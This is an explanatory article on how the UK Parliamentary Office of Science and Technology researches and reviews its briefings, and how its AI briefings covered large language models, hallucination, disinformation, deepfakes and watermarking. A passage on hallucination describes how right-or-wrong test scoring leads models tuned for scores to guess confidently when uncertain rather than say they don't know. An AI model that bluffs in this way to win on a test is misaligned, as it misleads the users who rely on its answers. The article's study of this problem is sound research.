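# How the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology briefed Parliament on generative AI and large language models

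## What POST is and how it produced its AI briefings

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a small research office inside the UK Parliament that writes impartial briefings on science and technology for both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, POST wrote a series of briefings on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the series concerns generative AI and large language models. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learn to process and produce language from very large amounts of text. The series began with a general explainer in December 2023 and a note on policy in January 2024, and POST was still adding to it in 2026.

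### POST's place in Parliament

A group of parliamentarians created POST in 1989, after members had pressed for several decades for more research capacity (Bennett 2026, *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*). Oliver Bennett is the Head of POST, so this is an insider's account, but it is also the fullest public description of how the office works. POST has 13 permanent staff and can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year. It covers subjects in the natural and social sciences where the evidence is new or especially complex (POST, *What we do*).

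POST sits in the same Commons department as the House of Commons Library, Parliament's largest group of researchers. The Library works faster than POST and closer to daily business. It supports the scrutiny of bills, prepares briefings for debates and helps MPs with constituency work. Its main readers are MPs and their staff, according to the House of Commons Library's *Editorial policy*. The House of Lords Library is its counterpart for peers. Both libraries also answer members' confidential questions on day-to-day matters, while POST answers questions only about its own recent publications because its team is too small to maintain general expertise.

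A select committee is a cross-party group of members that examines a government department or a broad subject. It takes evidence and publishes a report with conclusions and recommendations, to which the government must respond. Committees use POST's work heavily. POST's *Editorial policy* describes them as the people the office primarily supports, while Bennett defines its customers more widely, as members of both Houses, their staff and parliamentary teams.

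### From topic to publication

Any of those customers can suggest a topic. POST adds it to a longlist with ideas from its own staff and its Board, and asks Parliament's other research teams whether a briefing would duplicate their work. Staff then apply four criteria: how much the briefing would help parliamentarians do their jobs, whether the timing is right, whether POST's method would add anything, and whether the libraries have covered the subject or plan to.

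The surviving proposals go to the POST Board. According to POST's *About our board*, the Board meets quarterly and is made up of MPs and peers, roughly in proportion to party strength, along with senior officials and researchers nominated by the national academies. In 2026 its members include Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. POST lists the resulting projects as "approved work", but the Board's role is advisory. Under the editorial policy, POST's authors and its Head decide which topics to cover and what each briefing includes.

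POST then announces the project and calls for contributors, who usually have six to eight weeks to send in evidence through an online form with strict word limits. On most projects, a fellow does much of the research and drafting, supervised by a permanent member of staff. POST fellows are PhD students who spend 13 weeks in Parliament with funding from an outside research body, and about 30 come each year. Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New opportunities for the research community to engage with Parliament* (2026) describes a 2026 scheme, run by POST with the Nuffield Foundation, that was open to doctoral students past their first year and to people who had finished their doctorates within the previous 12 months.

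The AI reports came out of these fellowships, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Gajjar, 2024), a magazine article by POST's adviser on physical sciences and digital technology. A fellow has about three months, a short time for so large a subject, to learn the house style, read the literature, interview experts and get a text through review. POST does not expect to hold deep technical expertise in-house, so the quality of a briefing depends a good deal on which experts the fellow manages to reach.

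In Bennett's week-by-week timetable, the first three weeks are for settling the scope and reviewing the literature. The review is meant to give the fellow and supervisor a basic understanding, identify the main themes and find people to interview, not to be complete. It covers government papers and media articles as well as academic work. Interviews run from week two to week five, with a maximum of 15. If more people need to be heard, POST groups them into roundtables. Interviewees come from universities, companies, public interest organisations, the civil service and Parliament itself. A first draft is due by week eight, with a limit of 3,600 words plus a separate summary for members who don't have time to read the rest.

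Review has three stages. Two parliamentary researchers read the draft first, mainly for impartiality and accessibility. By week ten it goes to outside readers, who have ten working days and whom POST asks to comment only on impartiality, accuracy and focus. They include:

- the POST Board
- every contributor whom the text mentions by name or institution
- the relevant government department or regulator
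- contributors, academics among them, who represent the different perspectives on the subject

In week 13 the Head of POST and a professional editor make the final checks. POST then publishes the briefing online and puts printed copies in both Houses' libraries.

POST calls this peer review, though it differs somewhat from a scientific journal's. Many of the reviewers have a stake in the text, because interviewees see how it presents them and departments see how it describes their policies. They are well placed to catch a misstatement or a slant, but less likely to notice a gap that affects none of their interests. They do not control the result, since POST keeps editorial independence and warns that a briefing may not reflect the views of its contributors or reviewers.

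POST thanks 19 people by name in POSTnote 708, the January 2024 policy note. Eight of them reviewed the draft, as did members of the Board. The acknowledgements mention a literature review, interviews and external review, which fits Bennett's outline. But Bennett was describing the office in 2025, and the weekly timetable may have been looser in 2023.

### What impartiality rules out

Under POST's guidance, authors should use the most robust evidence, draw on a broad range of sources, describe the relevant perspectives and avoid emotive language. The rule that most shapes the AI briefings is that POST gives no conclusions or recommendations of its own. POSTnote 708, for example, reported that the UK had no dedicated AI legislation and that the government preferred to rely on existing laws and regulators. It added that some stakeholders wanted further measures, including mandatory impact assessments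 and bans on certain uses of AI, but did not say whether they were right. The closest a POSTnote comes to giving advice is a table of "policy considerations" that may appear at the end, listing factors a member might weigh.

This restraint can make POST's conclusions uncontroversial but too general to act on. Gajjar's 2024 article, for example, ends by observing that AI's effect on society will depend on how people use it, on regulation, geopolitics, access, ownership, safety measures and public attitudes. A committee can build a recommendation on the same facts, which Bennett writes is the main use committees make of POST's work. Even under the rule, somebody has to judge which perspectives are relevant and how much of a 3,600-word text each one gets.

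POST does not normally update a briefing after publishing it, except to correct factual errors. The December 2023 explainer therefore describes AI as it was then, when Google's Bard was still considered a cutting-edge system.

### POST's own use of AI

POST's editorial policy includes a statement on AI shared with the Commons Library. In it, the two offices say that people research, draft and review all their work, and that the offices take full responsibility for whatever they publish. Staff sometimes use AI tools, for instance to find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility.

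Bennett's account is more specific than the statement and goes a little further. POST prefers online interviews partly because they allow automatic transcription and AI summaries. It is experimenting with AI to review interview notes and shorten larger briefings. POST and an Open University academic also used an AI tool to help process submissions from hundreds of experts for a 2024 exercise to identify issues Parliament might face over the next five years. These uses are consistent with the statement, which gives only examples. But interviews are a core part of POST's evidence, and a faulty AI summary of one could put an error into a briefing before any reviewer saw it. Checking the summary against what the interviewee said would guard against this, but neither the statement nor Bennett describes such a check.

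Parliament as a whole has adopted AI cautiously. In *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (2026), Sarah Davies, a senior Commons official, describes guidance for all staff groups and further guidance for researchers on topics including prompts. Davies also reports promising results from a trial in which an AI agent searched and analysed the research department's internal files. Parliament had meanwhile paused the full rollout of Microsoft's Copilot assistant while staff checked that it would not bring up privileged documents.

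### The AI series

POST was writing about AI before ChatGPT. POSTnote 633, published in 2020, covered interpretable machine learning, or ways of making a system's decisions understandable to people. The December 2023 explainer cites it for the meaning of "algorithm".

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened one on large language models in July 2023. In November 2023 the Prime Minister hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries agreed a declaration and the UK and US governments announced national AI safety institutes. *Artificial intelligence* (Gajjar, 2023), an explainer that sets out this background, was published as POSTbrief 57 on 14 December, a month after the summit and while both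 inquiries were open. It came too late to help the committees scope their inquiries, which is one of the uses Bennett describes for POST's expertise, or to inform members before the summit.

Gajjar kept the explainer mostly to technical matters and left bias and regulation to POSTnote 708, which followed on 9 January 2024, according to POST's *Ansh Bhatnagar* author page. Most of the other dates below come from POST's *Digital technologies* archive. POST's *Latest research* describes the POSTnote as the flagship report, the POSTbrief as a detailed briefing for a more urgent need, and the rapid response as a short article on a fast-moving area. Horizon scans look ahead to issues that Parliament may face.

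| Date | Publication | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | POSTnote 633, on interpretable machine learning | How people can understand the decisions of machine-learning systems |
| 14 December 2023 | POSTbrief 57, *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* | What AI is, how it works, what it can do and what concerns it raises |
| 9 January 2024 | POSTnote 708, *Policy implications of artificial intelligence* | Benefits, risks, current regulation and possible future rules |
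| 23 January 2024 | POSTnote 712, *Use of artificial intelligence in education delivery and assessment* | Uses of AI by teachers and learners in schools, colleges and universities |
| 23 January 2024 | *Artificial intelligence (AI) glossary* | Key terms from POST's recent AI research |
| 26 April 2024 | POSTnote 719, *Disinformation: sources, spread and impact* | How and why disinformation spreads, its effects and the responses to it |
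| 2 May 2024 | Rapid response, *How is artificial intelligence affecting society?* | Effects on decisions, workplace rights, surveillance, civil liberties and intellectual property |
| 7 October 2024 | Horizon scan, *Artificial intelligence: ethics, governance and regulation* | How the UK should regulate AI while other countries take divergent approaches |
| 31 January 2025 | Two POSTnotes on AI and mental healthcare | Opportunities and delivery in one, ethics and regulation in the other |
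| 23 December 2025 | POSTnote 757, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* | Use of AI at work and its effects on jobs and conditions |

After the first two briefings, POST mostly covered AI one field at a time. It published the October 2024 scan on regulation on the same day as three other AI scans, which covered education and young people, the creative industries and the workforce. In January 2025 it published another scan, on AI, disinformation and cyber security. In 2026 it wrote about facial recognition in policing, then published rapid responses, which it dates to June and July, on AI for cyber resilience and on estimating people's ages from their faces. UK Parliament's *POST* feed also lists a POSTnote of 20 August on screen and AI use by children. A week later POST published a rapid response on AI and learning in schools, which reported possible gains in engagement and writing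 but limited evidence on longer-term effects.

POST's *Digital technologies* listings from January 2024 to March 2026 include no briefing with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) or AI safety in its title. The closest match is a project on the future of AI in POST's *Future research*, dated 28 July 2026. The project covers which models developers are making, what those models will be able to do and how safe they will be. POST had not published it by the end of November 2026.

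### Who used the briefings

Bennett counted 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited POST research of all kinds from January to July 2025. Three members cited it in one of these, a Commons debate on generative AI in schools on 8 July 2025. One speaker cited a POST briefing for the point that vulnerable pupils may gain most from AI's accessibility while being most susceptible to its harms (Parallel Parliament, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Such citations show that members had POST's work available, but not that it changed anyone's mind. As Bennett points out, they also miss private uses.

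POST's definitions of AI terms were used both inside and outside the office. POSTnote 712 refers readers to the December 2023 explainer for terms such as "machine learning", and the glossary collected the vocabulary in one place. According to Bennett, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee used POST research to define key terms in its 2024 inquiry into the future of news. A UK police science website lists POST's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) among its publications, with a short description that puts the key definitions first.

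## How POST explained large language models and hallucination

POSTbrief 57, an explainer published in December 2023, starts with machine learning in general and builds up to ChatGPT in steps. It contains no mathematics and requires no technical knowledge. Its description of how developers build large language models (LLMs) has mostly held up. However, it oversimplifies the causes of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output from a language model, and two of its most quotable figures need correcting.

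### From patterns in data to a chatbot

Gajjar explains that machine learning starts from sample data. A system finds patterns in the data, builds a model from them and applies the model to new data, for example to translate a text. In supervised learning, people first label the samples, for example as "cat" or "dog". In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns in unlabelled data, such as which items an online shop's customers tend to buy together. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from feedback, receiving positive values for "correct" behaviour and negative values for "wrong" behaviour.

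Developers usually design a standard AI model for one application. POST defines a foundation model as a machine learning model trained on so much data that developers can easily adapt it to a wide range of general tasks. An LLM is a foundation model for language. "Generative AI" describes a system by what it produces, so ChatGPT fits all three terms.

These LLMs are transformers, a type of artificial neural network (layers of connected computing units, each passing its results to the next). POST says a transformer learns how words and phrases relate to each other across vast amounts of text, then predicts which word should come next. The explainer doesn't show why those relations matter, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often chose each word by looking only at the two before it. After "She lost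 it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", whereas a transformer can also use "She". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the older model will be wrong at least half the time.

Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a specific dataset to improve it for a particular use. They can also have people rate its answers and use the ratings as feedback for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI did to reduce ChatGPT's inaccurate or harmful outputs.

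POST says little about a third way of adapting a model, describing the task in the prompt. The main finding of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, was that this method can work. The researchers gave the model instructions or worked examples, typically 10 to 100, without further training. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% without examples and 71.2% with them. Anyone who types instructions into a chatbot relies on this ability, but a reader of POST's explainer could easily conclude that adapting a foundation model always means training it again.

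The explainer's definition of an LLM is also muddled about parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It says models learn parameters from factors such as "the model size and training data". But a model's size is normally its number of parameters, which for GPT-3 was 175 billion.

### What drove progress, and what LLMs could not do

POST names four drivers of recent advances in AI: more data, more computing power, investment in computing infrastructure and new uses of algorithms. It cites an estimate that a foundation model released in 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as a noteworthy model from 2012. The algorithms are transformers and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and a second tries to tell it from real data.

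The section on investment fits poorly with the other three. Its examples are publicly funded UK projects, such as a £900 million commitment to a supercomputer and an AI research resource. The government announced that money in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, so it cannot have driven the advances that POST was explaining. The section does not mention technology companies' own spending on computing.

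Gajjar lists four limitations of LLMs: they have a restricted ability to process linguistic differences, do not consistently construct accurate phrases, have a limited ability to understand contexts and need large resources for training. Gajjar describes each in a few words, without examples or measurements, so it is hard to tell when a later model has overcome one. The explainer also says that transformers allow "a greater level of comprehension" than before, while its section on hallucination says that LLMs cannot identify whether their phrases make sense. POST does not explain how these statements fit together, though both can be defended, since a model may use context better and still have no reliable check on truth.

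### Two figures at their origin

POST wrote that the model behind ChatGPT 3.5 "was trained using 300 billion words obtained from internet text", citing a *BBC Science Focus* article. Brown and colleagues' paper gives the same number, but for tokens, the whole words or parts of words into which a model splits text. By the common rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words.

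The 300 billion figure is also smaller than the full collection used for GPT-3, which held about 499 billion tokens across five sources. The developers drew on the better sources more often, so during training the model processed less than half of the filtered web pages but went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times. The paper describes GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT, so it does not show how much text was used to train the later model. POST repeated the figure of 300 billion words in its January 2024 glossary.

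Gajjar also writes that training "ChatGPT-3" consumed 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh), equivalent to the annual energy consumption of around 477 average UK households. He cites the energy regulator Ofgem and an article in *Wired*. The 1,287 MWh figure is an estimate for GPT-3 from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021); no model was called "ChatGPT-3".

The household comparison works only for electricity. According to Ofgem's *Average gas and electricity usage*, a typical household in England, Scotland and Wales used 2,700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity and 11,500 kWh of gas a year. At those rates, 1,287,000 kWh equals a year's electricity for 477 households, but a year's electricity and gas for only 91. Ofgem has since revised its typical values, with effect from July 2026 (*Review of typical domestic consumption values*). The second row below uses the newer values,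 as quoted in Wood's British Gas guide, *What is the average energy bill in the UK?*

| Typical household use per year | Households, electricity only | Households, electricity and gas |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 kWh electricity, 11,500 kWh gas | 477 | 91 |
| 2,500 kWh electricity, 9,500 kWh gas | 515 | 107 |

Comparing electricity with electricity is reasonable, because data centres run on it. POST's mistake was to write "energy".

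The 1,287 MWh figure is an estimate, and an earlier one was much lower. *Carbontracker* (2020) put GPT-3's training at 679 billion joules, or about 189 MWh, roughly the electricity 70 households use in a year. It assumed that the chips ran at their full rated speed throughout. The 2021 study's estimate is better because it used performance and power figures that OpenAI had measured, but the nearly sevenfold gap shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

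### Why the likeliest word can be false

POST explained hallucination in terms of how LLMs are trained. LLMs generate text by predicting the most likely words from patterns in their training data, and they are "unable to identify if the phrases they generate make sense or are accurate". They can therefore produce text that sounds plausible but is wrong. Biased training data and a lack of up-to-date information can cause further errors.

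A made-up example shows how this happens. A model has to continue the sentence "The novelist Edith Marsh was born in", but its training text barely mentions that she was born in York.

| Next word | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| London | 46% |
| Manchester | 14% |
| Leeds | 9% |
| York | 3% |
| All other words | 28% |

"London" ranks highest because many sentences about novelists in the training text continue that way and there is almost nothing about Marsh herself to outweigh them, so the model produces a fluent but false sentence. Chatbots usually pick words with some randomness instead of always taking the top one, so a second attempt might give "Leeds". Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

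Prediction usually gives the right answer about a famous person, such as Einstein's birthday, because the training text repeats the fact many times. Prediction alone therefore doesn't explain hallucination. A fuller explanation has to cover which facts a model will get wrong and why it answers anyway.

### Which facts models get wrong

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, approach this through a simpler task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model that generates text can also do this sorting, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, they prove that

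error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ.

The sorting test is half valid statements and half random errors. The ratio in brackets is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary training tends to keep it small.

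Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. The theory gives a minimum error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. GPT-3's results fit this loosely. It scored 71.2% on trivia but 29.9% on another set of questions that Brown and colleagues thought might test very fine-grained knowledge from Wikipedia.

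The theory changes POST's account in two ways. POST is right that bad data also causes hallucination, but the proof shows that errors appear even when every training statement is true, so cleaning the data would not be enough. The proof also applies to any model that developers fit to the overall pattern of a body of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time.

*New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations, keeps the older explanation that next-word prediction causes the problem, and expects hallucination to last as long as models rely on that mechanism. The mathematics supports Kalai and colleagues instead. They also point out that hallucination is not inevitable, since it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, though it would be of little use. Such a system would have a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and would reply "I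 don't know" to everything else.

POST could hardly have included this work, because an early version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), came out only a month before the explainer. That version also defined truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2023 framework counts a statement as a fact only if it is in the source documents, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

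### Why models answer anyway

POST's claim that LLMs are "unable to identify" inaccurate phrases is too strong. POST cites *A Survey of Hallucination in "Large" Foundation Models* (Rawte, Sheth and Das, 2023), but the same survey describes research in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave false explanations for wrong answers. The researchers suggested that the models could recognise some of those statements as false when asked about them separately. Kalai and colleagues cite further evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is right. They also reproduce OpenAI's finding that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions roughly matched how often it was correct. Developers can use these signals, although they are imperfect.

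Models often guess despite such signals, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On the invented figures above, answering "London" scores 0.46 points on average and answering "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned to score well will say "London". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

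Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on the other 40, and the second declines to answer them. A test that counts only correct answers gives them the same score, although the second model is much safer to rely on. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question and deducting points for errors. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. "London", with a 46% chance of being right, would then earn 0.46 minus 0.54, or −0.08 points on average, so "I don't know", which scores zero, becomes the better reply.

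This argument about incentives includes no measurement of how much hallucination would disappear if the marking changed. Its proposed remedy, rewarding models for expressing uncertainty, is missing from POST's account.

### POST's remedies and the problem of over-trust

The explainer reports that an academic review, the Rawte survey, suggested three ways to address hallucination: combining human judgement with AI evaluation systems, fine-tuning models, and improving AI's ability to check data for biases and inaccuracies. Rawte and colleagues list all three as possible directions for future research. By human judgement, they mean collecting people's assessments of AI output and using them to train automated evaluators. A member of Parliament would more naturally read POST's phrase as advice to have a person check an answer before anyone acts on it, which is sensible but isn't what Rawte and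 colleagues proposed.

POST also left out methods that let the model draw on outside sources, such as a database of facts, which the survey describes as already under study. The omission is odd because POST names a lack of up-to-date information as one cause of hallucination. Outside sources do not completely solve the problem, because a search can miss the answer and leave the model to guess.

The survey was a weak source for an account that cites it four times in five short paragraphs. The survey's table of methods credits a 2007 surgical paper on severe sepsis with a measure of whether text can be traced to its sources, apparently because the paper's title contains the word "attributable".

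Fine-tuning has a mixed record. Kalai and colleagues report that training after the first stage reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but they also cite work in which fine-tuning on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first and later raised it. POST soon became more careful on this point. In *Use of artificial intelligence in education delivery and assessment* (POSTnote 712), Felix and Webb (2024) kept the explanation that LLMs predict text with limited understanding of context. But they added that fine-tuning "cannot completely prevent" occasional false or biased outputs, and that teachers may need to review LLM outputs, which reduces the time saved.

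People may skip that review. POST warned in the explainer that people tend to favour automated decisions or advice, and workplace evidence now supports this concern. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, describe global research in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure does not show how often the output was wrong. Lockey and Gillespie also report that Deloitte Australia apologised after a A$440,000 report for the federal government was found to contain several AI-generated errors.

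## How POST covered disinformation and deepfakes

POST was concerned that generative AI could make false content easier to produce. If more people can make convincing fakes with less skill and time, more fakes will circulate, and people may lose trust in online content and in elections. Later evidence supports the first part of that argument. POST never predicted that AI fakes would change a UK election result, and there is little sign that they have, but fakes can do damage without changing a result.

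### From cheaper fakes to lost trust

Gajjar's December 2023 explainer covered disinformation and deepfakes in less than a page. Gajjar wrote that AI can generate realistic text, images and video, which makes deepfakes possible and may make it easier for malicious actors to produce disinformation at scale. This could affect public trust in online content, including election information. According to POST's summary of key points, POSTnote 708 listed disinformation among the implications of AI and said that AI brought both risks and benefits to democracy. The POST glossary cites that note for the claim that generative AI has "lowered the barrier" to making deepfakes.

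Gajjar's spring 2024 article makes the argument most fully. Deepfakes had been around for years, but they used to take skill and time to make, and now anyone with basic IT skills could make one more easily. With elections approaching, Gajjar wrote, there were questions about how AI-generated falsehoods might affect elections, trust in online content and institutions, and divisions in society. Gajjar's example was a viral audio clip in which the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, seemed to make inflammatory remarks about Armistice Day. Police investigated the clip, in which a fake Khan suggested holding Remembrance weekend a week later.

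As fakes became cheaper to produce, more of them circulated. In *False and Misleading Information*, a review for the Government Office for Science, Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed monthly briefings from European fact-checkers. AI-generated content first appeared in the briefings in March 2023, with a few fake images, such as one of Donald Trump's arrest. It made up 10% of all the false content in July 2025 and 16% in December. These shares depend on what fact-checkers choose to check and describe Europe as a whole, but they rose as POST had expected.

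Gajjar also thought AI tools could benefit democracy by helping voters understand manifestos and find the party closest to their priorities. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports that the think tank Demos later found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbots' answers about elections, so voters would have to check what they were told.

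### What counts as a deepfake

The explainer defines deepfakes as "pictures and video that are deliberately altered to generate misinformation and disinformation". This definition leaves out sound, although POST's best-known example was an audio clip. The IET's *Is disinformation distorting democracy* reports that another fake recording, of Keir Starmer swearing, spread on the opening day of Labour's conference in October 2023. Both clips predate the explainer.

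Later definitions of deepfakes include audio. Baird and colleagues define them as AI-generated images, audio or video that can show real people saying and doing things they never said or did. Before the May 2026 elections, the Electoral Commission launched a system to detect fake audio as well as video. Leaving out audio matters because a voice is enough for some of the most practical election tricks. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell warned in January 2025 of automated calls in which a fake candidate or official tells voters that their polling station has closed.

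The definition also conflicts with the Government definitions that POST quotes just below it. The Government defines disinformation as false information that people create and spread deliberately to deceive, and misinformation as "the inadvertent spread of false information". Deliberately altering a picture to mislead people fits the definition of disinformation, not misinformation. POST may have meant that other people pass on deliberate fakes in good faith, which does happen, but then "misinformation" describes the sharing rather than the maker's intent. Gajjar's 2024 article avoids the problem by referring to "false information", though it still mentions only pictures and video. The glossary keeps the original wording.

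A definition based on the maker's purpose can also miss deepfakes that aren't meant to deceive. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a politician may want to humiliate her and not care whether anyone believes it. During the 2024 election, climate campaigners used a deepfake as political comment, to point out how few debate questions concerned the environment. Baird and colleagues' definition covers both cases because it depends on what the content shows.

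The purpose of such content is also hard to establish. In May 2026 the BBC's Marianna Spring told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee about AI-generated videos on British politics, which showed invented shoppers complaining about halal meat and invented protesters at "patriotic" events (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She traced some content of this kind to people in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and the Maldives. Some creators found it funny, some wanted clicks and others seemed to have a political aim, so similar videos could be satire or disinformation depending on who made them. For this reason Baird and colleagues recommend that policy look first at the effect on audiences. They add that intent still matters, and that researchers can sometimes infer it from inconsistencies in what people say and do.

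### Watermarks and provenance records

Gajjar discussed one remedy, the AI watermark, which is a recognisable signal embedded in AI-generated content to identify it. A watermark can help limit the spread of deepfakes, indicate who made the content and establish whether it is authentic. Gajjar listed several problems with watermarks but did not explain how text can carry a hidden signal, which makes the problems hard to follow.

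In one common method, the model slightly favours words from a secret list that keeps changing as the text goes on. If half of all words would be on the list by chance, a 200-word passage by a human writer would contain about 100 of them. If a detector that knows the list counts 140, the odds of that by chance are below one in a million.

Most of the problems POST lists follow from this. The watermark is easy to remove, because anyone who rewrites the passage will replace many of the favoured words and the count will fall back towards 100. Favouring some words can also make the text sound unnatural. Someone who works out the list can plant the watermark in a genuine text to discredit it. If the watermark also identifies the user, it could be used to track what that person generates. POST added that some watermarks work only on certain datasets, which limits them to fine-tuned models.

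A watermark helps only when the tool's developer has added one, which POST did not mention. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that content is genuine. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that foreign networks generally seem to prefer freely available tools with weaker safety restrictions, though he said the evidence was limited. Those tools are probably the least likely to mark their output.

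By 2026 watermarks had some practical use. At the same hearing, an MP recalled a video that pointed out the watermark of Google's Gemini, and praised BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, for teaching people what to look for. The Elections Act 2022 requires online campaign material to carry an imprint, but the imprint does not have to show whether anyone has edited the material digitally. In January 2025 Stockwell proposed adding a provenance record, which would stay attached to the advert and show who had edited it and how. A year later, in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), the Government listed the Online Safety Act, media literacy and a taskforce on defending democracy among its safeguards against AI-generated political misinformation. It did not mention watermarks or provenance records.

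Even reliable labels on AI-generated content may not change how people respond to it. Spring found people commenting that they knew a video was AI-generated but agreed with it anyway.

### POSTnote 719 on belief and behaviour

In April 2024 POST published POSTnote 719, a briefing devoted to disinformation. The University of Zurich's *Disinformation* page reproduces its introduction and links the briefing with Sacha Altay, who studies misinformation. In the introduction, POST said that the UK Government and the United Nations, among others, regarded disinformation as a high risk because it could promote social unrest, undermine elections and worsen polarisation. POST also acknowledged that disinformation and misinformation can be hard to tell apart in practice.

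POST was cautious about how disinformation affects people. Transparency International UK's *Democracy and Respect Summit* (2025) summarises the findings. People who knowingly share disinformation may do so to further a political agenda or gain social approval, and need not believe it themselves. Sharing misinformation by mistake is more common. People are more likely to believe a false claim if it fits their existing views, provokes an emotion such as anger or envy, comes from a source they trust or reaches them repeatedly. Changes in behaviour usually have several causes, including earlier beliefs, cultural or religious values, education and location.

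The number of shares or views is therefore a poor measure of how many people a fake has persuaded. Anyone who claims that a fake changed votes would have to separate its effect from everything else that influenced those voters.

The research that Baird and colleagues collected mostly fits this account, but it also shows that misinformation can have real effects. They describe extensive evidence that people are harder to persuade of things that contradict their beliefs. They also cite a review, co-authored by Altay, of 64 randomised trials with 37,552 participants. Exposure to health misinformation damaged people's knowledge, attitudes or intentions in 49% of cases. People do not always act on their intentions, but other studies have linked exposure to misinformation and partisan media to more hate crime and to changes in compliance with pandemic measures. Most of the reviews that Baird and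 colleagues found concern health, and there is much less evidence on democracy.

### AI in elections since 2023

In May 2024, a month after POSTnote 719, the Turing Institute reported that it had found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 (17%) of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 (see King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*). Some of the 112 had not yet happened, so the final number could have been higher. The count did not measure whether the interference worked, but the researchers found limited evidence that AI had stopped any candidate from winning.

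Figures for the UK vary widely. Stockwell gave three at the May 2026 hearing, including early results from the Electoral Commission's detection pilot. Eichler (2026) gives another in an article on the pilot. The last comes from a poll that Cooke (2026) reported in *The Independent*. This appears to be the online survey of 2,005 adults described in Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026).

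| Election | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 general election | 16 | Deepfakes and other AI-made disinformation that went viral | Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee |
| 2024 general election | 6% | Voters surveyed who could recall a specific political deepfake | Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee |
| 2024 general election | About 25% | Voters who reported seeing or hearing a deepfake | Eichler |
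| May 2026 elections | 10 in 900,000 | Posts analysed in the pilot that raised concern | Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee |
| May 2026 elections | 16% | People who said they had met political deepfakes more than five times | Cooke |

These figures can all be right. Recalling a particular fake is harder than saying yes to a general question, and some people will have mistaken genuine material for a deepfake or failed to notice a fake. The ten posts in the pilot were ones that might, for example, damage the election process or mislead people about how to vote, so the count would leave out many other political fakes. The count also doesn't measure audience size, and Spring had seen single posts from accounts that share AI fakes get millions of views.

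Stockwell found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election in 2024. There were few of them compared with other falsehoods, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw them often already agreed with the message. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, which did more than 450 hours of monitoring during the UK campaign, concluded that the campaign had been defined by political spin and misinformation on social media rather than sophisticated deepfakes. In its January 2026 answer, the Government said that recent UK elections "did not see the scale and sophistication of AI anticipated", but that the issue remained important.

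This is good evidence against the fear that one well-timed deepfake would decide a national election. It can't rule out smaller effects, because no researcher can expose half an electorate to disinformation and compare the votes. Stockwell thought local elections were more vulnerable because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. In 2026 several people told Spring that videos exaggerating the decline of British cities, many of them made with AI, had affected their vote in the local elections. These interviews can't show how common such effects were. Full Fact (2026) expects the next general election to differ from earlier ones because AI search tools and chatbots are becoming a normal way to get political information.

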